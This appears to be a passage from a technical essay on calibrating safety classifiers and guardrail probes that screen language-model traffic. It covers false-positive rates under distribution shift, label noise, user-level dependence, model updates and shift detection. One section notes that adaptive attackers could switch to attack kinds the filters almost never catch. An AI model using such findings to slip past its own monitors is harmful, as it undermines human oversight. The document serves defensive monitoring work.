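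Usually only some of the new messages score above the cutoff. If a share s of benign traffic moves to a topic on which the filter's false-positive rate is a, and the rate on the rest stays at α, the overall rate becomes (1 − s)α + s·a. The rate a can be very high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier generation of Anthropic's filters, trained to block information about chemical weapons, flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. If a filter flagged hard chemistry questions at the GPQA rate and 0.1% of all other benign messages, its overall false-positive rate would double to 0.2% when hard chemistry questions made up about 0.4% of benign traffic.

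The difference is smaller for questions from ordinary users, but still far larger than sampling error. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the filter blocked 3.4% that the chatbot would have answered (standard deviation about 0.6 points). On 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's own service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (standard deviation about 0.1 points).

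Sharma and colleagues chose their cutoffs to satisfy separate limits on several sets of benign prompts, including one of harmless prompts that look harmful. This gives some protection, because the false-positive rate on a mixture is a weighted average of the rates on its parts. A filter that stays under a cap on each source therefore stays under it on every mixture of those sources, but this guarantee does not cover a source the operator left out.

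In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of distribution shift from that of sample size. They used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set cutoffs that would cap the false-positive rate at 5%, then applied those cutoffs to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign prompts, depending on which language model it monitored. Sampling error with 200 examples has a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. MTK's false-positive rate was lower when they calibrated it on equally small sets of real users' prompts, so the source of the examples caused the excess.

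Setting the cutoff on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the filter then caught fewer attacks. For the version that monitors Llama-2, average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The old cutoff caught so many attacks because it also flagged almost a quarter of real users' benign prompts.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a guardrail on AI agents. At its cutoff, the guardrail flagged none of the 192 benign calibration replies from each of two models. If those replies were independent, the false-positive rate would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's benign replies and 35.9% of the other's. Both increases are larger than the doubling Bista and colleagues saw when they calibrated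 an email filter on one source and tested it on another.

### A change in prevalence or in the weights

A change in how common harm is moves the cutoff that minimises the weighted cost, though both error rates at a fixed cutoff stay the same. Write r(t) for log(f1(t)/f0(t)), the logarithm of the ratio between the harmful and benign score curves. The best cutoff satisfies

r(t*) = log(w0/w1) = log(c0/c1) + log((1 − π)/π).

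If the right-hand side changes by Δ, the best cutoff moves by about Δ/r′(t*). A sharper filter has a steeper r, so its best cutoff moves less.

For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart, r′ equals μ everywhere. In the bell-curve model of the Gemini probe, μ is 3.82, so doubling a small prevalence lowers the best cutoff by log(2)/3.82, or 0.18. That is twice the cutoff's sampling standard deviation of 0.09. An operator who keeps the old cutoff has a miss rate of 9.6%, compared with 6.8% at the new best cutoff. The weighted cost is then about 7% above the minimum, whereas sampling error adds only 1.7% to it on average.

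The operator also has to estimate the prevalence and the two costs. In the same model, an error of a factor of 1.4 in the ratio w0/w1 moves the cutoff as much as one standard deviation of sampling error, and few operators know the ratio that precisely. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, estimating the prevalence to about that accuracy takes a random sample of about 85,000 labelled messages, which would contain eight or nine harmful ones. Labelling more messages does not help the operator determine how many false alarms one miss is worth.

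Once the operator has new weights, they can minimise the new weighted error on the old evaluation set, because the score curves haven't changed.

### Wrong labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of everything else. A message whose true probability of harm is p then gets a harmful label with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p.

With equal costs, the operator looks for the score where a label is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which is also where p is one half. Label errors therefore leave the best cutoff in place, but they reduce the slope there from k to (1 − 2ρ)k. The cutoff's error depends on k²n, so keeping it the same takes (1 − 2ρ)^(-2) times as many labels, which is 1.23 times as many for ρ = 5%, 1.56 for 10% and 2.8 for 20%. The same factor applies to Le Cam's lower bound, because the relative entropy between the two populations is multiplied by (1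 − 2ρ)², so a better method would not avoid the extra labelling.

Disagreement between annotators can be used to estimate how many more labels are needed to make up for labelling errors. If two annotators make independent errors at rate ρ, they disagree on a share D = 2ρ(1 − ρ) of examples. The number of labels has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which equals 1/(1 − 2D). In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, annotators disagreed on 14.2% of 1,440 responses, which implies about 40% more labels.

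That factor is too low if disagreement concentrates near the cutoff, where the labels matter most. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected ratings of prompts that an existing filter had misclassified, and annotators agreed most on the clearly safe and clearly harmful ones. Their overall kappa was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators disagree on 30% of the messages near the cutoff, the operator needs 2.5 times as many labels.

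Annotators can also have high raw agreement overall but label rare categories inconsistently. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed on more than 97% of labels for scams, but scams were harder to label consistently than adult content. The kappa for labelling posts as hateful, offensive or neutral was 0.50.

### When wrong labels move the target

When false positives and misses are weighted unequally, even symmetric label errors move the cutoff. If an evaluation set has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and the false-positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate, the best cutoff is the score at which attacks outnumber benign prompts by ten to one. If 5% of labels are wrong, the labelled ratio reaches ten to one only where the true ratio is 21 to one. In the bell-curve model of the Gemini probe, that raises the cutoff by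 about 0.19, or two sampling standard deviations. If 10% are wrong, harmful labels never outnumber benign ones by more than nine to one, and with enough data a cutoff chosen by counting errors flags nothing.

An operator who knows ρ can correct for this by changing the target probability to the one the noisy labels would give at the correct cutoff. Bias towards one label is harder to correct, because someone has to decide which annotator is right.

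Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. The annotators agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, but the first marked 161 as harmful and the second marked 103. These figures imply that most of the disagreement was in one direction, with 68 pairs marked harmful only by the first annotator and 10 only by the second.

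The second annotator accepted about 58% of the first one's harmful labels. If that share were the same at every score in the running example, where the probability of harm equals the score, the probability that the second annotator labels a message harmful would reach one half at a score of 0.87 instead of 0.5. A filter with that cutoff would misclassify 38% of messages by the first annotator's standard, instead of 25%. More labels from the second annotator would only make the operator more confident in the wrong cutoff.

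When the cap on false alarms is tight, the cutoff is especially sensitive to harmful examples labelled as benign. These usually score high, so they take up places at the top of the sorted list of benign-labelled examples. If they make up 0.05% of that list and score above the cutoff, a filter with a 0.1% cap flags only about 0.05% of truly benign messages. If they make up 0.1% or more, the cutoff can end up above most harmful messages.

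Labels can also measure something other than what the filter is meant to block. Mishra and colleagues compared labels for malicious prompts with labels for harmful answers across 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, and the two agreed on 50.5% of them. Just over half of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were labelled harmful, mostly because the models had answered safely. An operator who wants to block harmful answers would therefore get a very different cutoff using prompt labels than using answer labels.

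A written policy can make labels more consistent. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave two language models the published policies behind six safety datasets and had them relabel 150 items. Their labels matched the originals with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. But labels can follow a policy that doesn't describe what the operator wants to block, and two models may share the same mistakes.

### Messages that resemble one another

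If one person sends twenty similar messages, the filter will tend to flag all of them or none. Let g be the number of messages per user and r the correlation between the filter's decisions on two messages from the same user. For measuring an error rate, n messages are worth only

n / (1 + (g − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose an operator has 10,000 benign messages from 500 users, 20 from each, and r is 0.3. They are worth about 1,500 independent messages. With a cap of 0.1%, the relative standard deviation of the false-positive rate is then about 82%, instead of 32%.

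Collecting more messages from the same 500 users hardly helps, because the effective sample size never exceeds 500/0.3, or about 1,700. The operator needs more users. They can resample whole users instead of single messages to get an interval that accounts for the dependence between messages from the same user. Published intervals sometimes omit this kind of dependence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that its intervals leave out any dependence between coding sessions from the same repository.

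Dependence between messages often matters less when estimating the cutoff that minimises a weighted loss. The noise in comparing two nearby cutoffs comes only from messages that score between them, and in a large set few of those messages come from the same user. Near-duplicates are an exception. A hundred copies of one attack have almost the same score and the same label, so they count as a single example.

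### Attackers who respond to the filter

The theory assumes that the scores of harmful messages are drawn from a fixed distribution f1. But attackers change what they send when a filter blocks it, so f1 depends on the filter and its cutoff. More examples from the same collection of attacks make the measured miss rate more precise for those attacks, but they don't make it a better forecast of the miss rate after attackers adapt.

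Cisco, writing about its own detectors, describes the harmful examples in a training set as a record of past attacks rather than a stable sample of future ones. This is one reason the company sets cutoffs from benign scores alone. A cutoff set this way still caps false alarms when attackers change tactics, as long as benign traffic stays the same, but its miss rate can rise to as much as 100%.

The average miss rate can change even if attackers invent nothing new. At a 5% cap calibrated on real users' prompts, the version of MTK that monitors Llama-3 caught 74% of attacks on average across the twelve kinds that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, but it caught 96% of one kind and 0.2% of another. If attackers switched to the second kind, nearly all attacks would get through an unchanged filter. The highest miss rate over all known kinds of attack is therefore a safer figure than the average,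 because no mixture of those kinds can exceed it, though kinds that nobody has collected still could.

### Detecting a shift from the scores

An operator can check for changes in traffic without labelling any examples by comparing recent filter scores with older ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four filters and five kinds of shift, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes for each combination, or 800 simulated streams in all. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. The monitor used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference set. It raised an alarm when the gap exceeded a level rarely reached in streams without a shift.

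The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. In 694 of them, or 86.8%, the first alarm came after the shift began, and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 messages. False-alarm rates on streams without a shift ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the filter.

These shifts were very large, since the new prompts were mostly harmful and completely replaced the harmless ones. Leong cautions that the test measures whether a constructed change in scores is detected, not whether a loss of accuracy is. In a simulation where only some of the new messages were different, at least 20% had to differ for the KS monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. Two methods that accumulate small deviations could detect it when 4% differed, after more than 900 messages.

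A shift too small for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to detect can still push a filter over a tight cap on its false-positive rate. With a window of 100 scores, the test has a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points even when the reference distribution is known perfectly, while a shift of 0.1 percentage points can double a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test would need nearly two million scores to detect a shift that small. Counting how many benign messages exceed the cutoff requires far less data, since a sample of a few thousand benign messages is enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% most of the time.

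The KS monitor also raises false alarms when benign prompts are more varied. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code, the false-alarm rate for one filter rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### Adapting after an alarm

To adapt after an alarm, Leong's system gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. It trains a simple model to tell old messages from new ones and derives the weights from that model's predictions. The goal is a set of plausible labels that includes the true one 90% of the time.

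For three of the four filters, the weighting failed without warning. The model separated old messages from new ones perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the system hardly adapted. The messages were easy to separate partly because each was described by hundreds or thousands of numbers. When Leong reduced this to 32 numbers per message, the share of correct label sets on one kind of shift rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

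This is weak evidence that the method would work in practice. Leong tested it on only one kind of shift. The calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the traffic, which the theory behind the weighting doesn't allow. If old examples have nothing in common with new traffic, no weights can make them representative, and the operator has to label new messages.

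### Recalibrating when the model changes

Some filters use the internal activations of the language model they protect, so updating that model changes their scores even if the traffic stays the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set cutoffs for a 1% false-positive rate and kept those cutoffs when they updated the model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

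In another comparison, the rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the miss rate rose from 26% to 64%. Standard checks would overlook these failures because AUROC, the probability that a harmful prompt scores above a benign one, never changed by more than 0.006. Nearly all scores had shifted together, so their ranking barely changed but the cutoff was in the wrong place.

This error is easy to repair without new labels. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and set the cutoff again. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, the false-positive rate, averaged over many random splits of the data, returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A single operator with 1,000 prompts would still have a relative sampling error of about 32%, but that is far better than a rate fifteen times too high.

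The stored prompts must actually be benign. In Shire and Kim's test, replacing 1% of them with high-scoring harmful prompts caused the recalibrated filter to flag fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. With a 1% cap on false positives and 1,000 examples, the cutoff is about the tenth-highest score, so ten such prompts can determine it. An operator should therefore control who can add to the set and review its highest-scoring examples by hand.

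### What production flag rates show

A busy service can measure its total flag rate precisely, as Anthropic's production refusal rates illustrate. At a million messages a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 32 if messages are independent. A rise to 0.11% adds 100 flags a day and would usually be visible within a day or two.

Misses are very hard to detect in the same data. Suppose that 100 of the million messages are harmful and the miss rate jumps from 10% to 50%. The filter then raises 40 fewer flags out of about 1,090, which is hardly more than the daily noise. Averaging over a month would reveal the drop but not its cause, because a fall in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.096% would reduce the total by the same amount.

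Reviewing a sample of flagged messages shows whether a change in the number of flags comes from harmful or benign traffic. But to calculate the miss rate, the operator needs to know how many harmful messages got through as well as how many were caught. At a miss rate of 10%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one miss.

### When more labels are the wrong purchase

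For a cap α, the sampling error of the false-positive rate is about √(α/m), and a shift of size ε can add up to ε. The two are equal when

m = α/ε².

With a cap of 0.1% and a possible shift of 0.001, sampling error falls to the size of the shift at 1,000 benign examples. An operator who already has 10,000 and can't rule out such a shift gains little from another 90,000 drawn from the same source. If the operator can keep the shift below 0.0001, sampling error is larger than the shift up to 100,000 examples.

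The table compares the other errors with sampling error. The first two rows use published measurements, and the rest are calculated from the examples above.

| Departure | Effect | Sampling standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts instead of real users' prompts, 5% cap | False-positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2% | 1.5 points |
| Model update, 1% cap | False-positive rate up to 15.1% | 0.3 points |
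| Prevalence doubles, Gemini model | Best cutoff moves by 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Annotators miss 42% of harm, running example | Chosen cutoff moves by 0.37 | 0.051 with 1,000 labels |
| 10% of labels wrong at random, equal costs | Standard deviation rises to 0.059 | 0.051 with 1,000 labels |
| 20 messages per user, 0.1% cap | Relative standard deviation rises to 82% | 32% with 10,000 messages |

More labels solve the problem only in the fifth row, where about 560 extra labels restore the original precision. In the last row, they help if they come from new users. In the other rows, the money is better spent on a recent sample of real traffic, a new cutoff after each model update, an estimate of the prevalence, or a clearer labelling policy.

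An operator can tell which case applies by labelling a few thousand recent benign messages and counting how many the current filter flags. If the rate differs from the expected one by much more than sampling error allows, the old examples no longer represent the traffic. If it doesn't, sampling error may well be the main problem, as it is in an example from Berlin with 50,000 benign examples and a target of 0.1%. There, refining how the method reads rates from sorted scores changes them by about 0.6% of their value, while sampling error is about ±28%. Berlin concludes that only more benign examples would reduce the error much.
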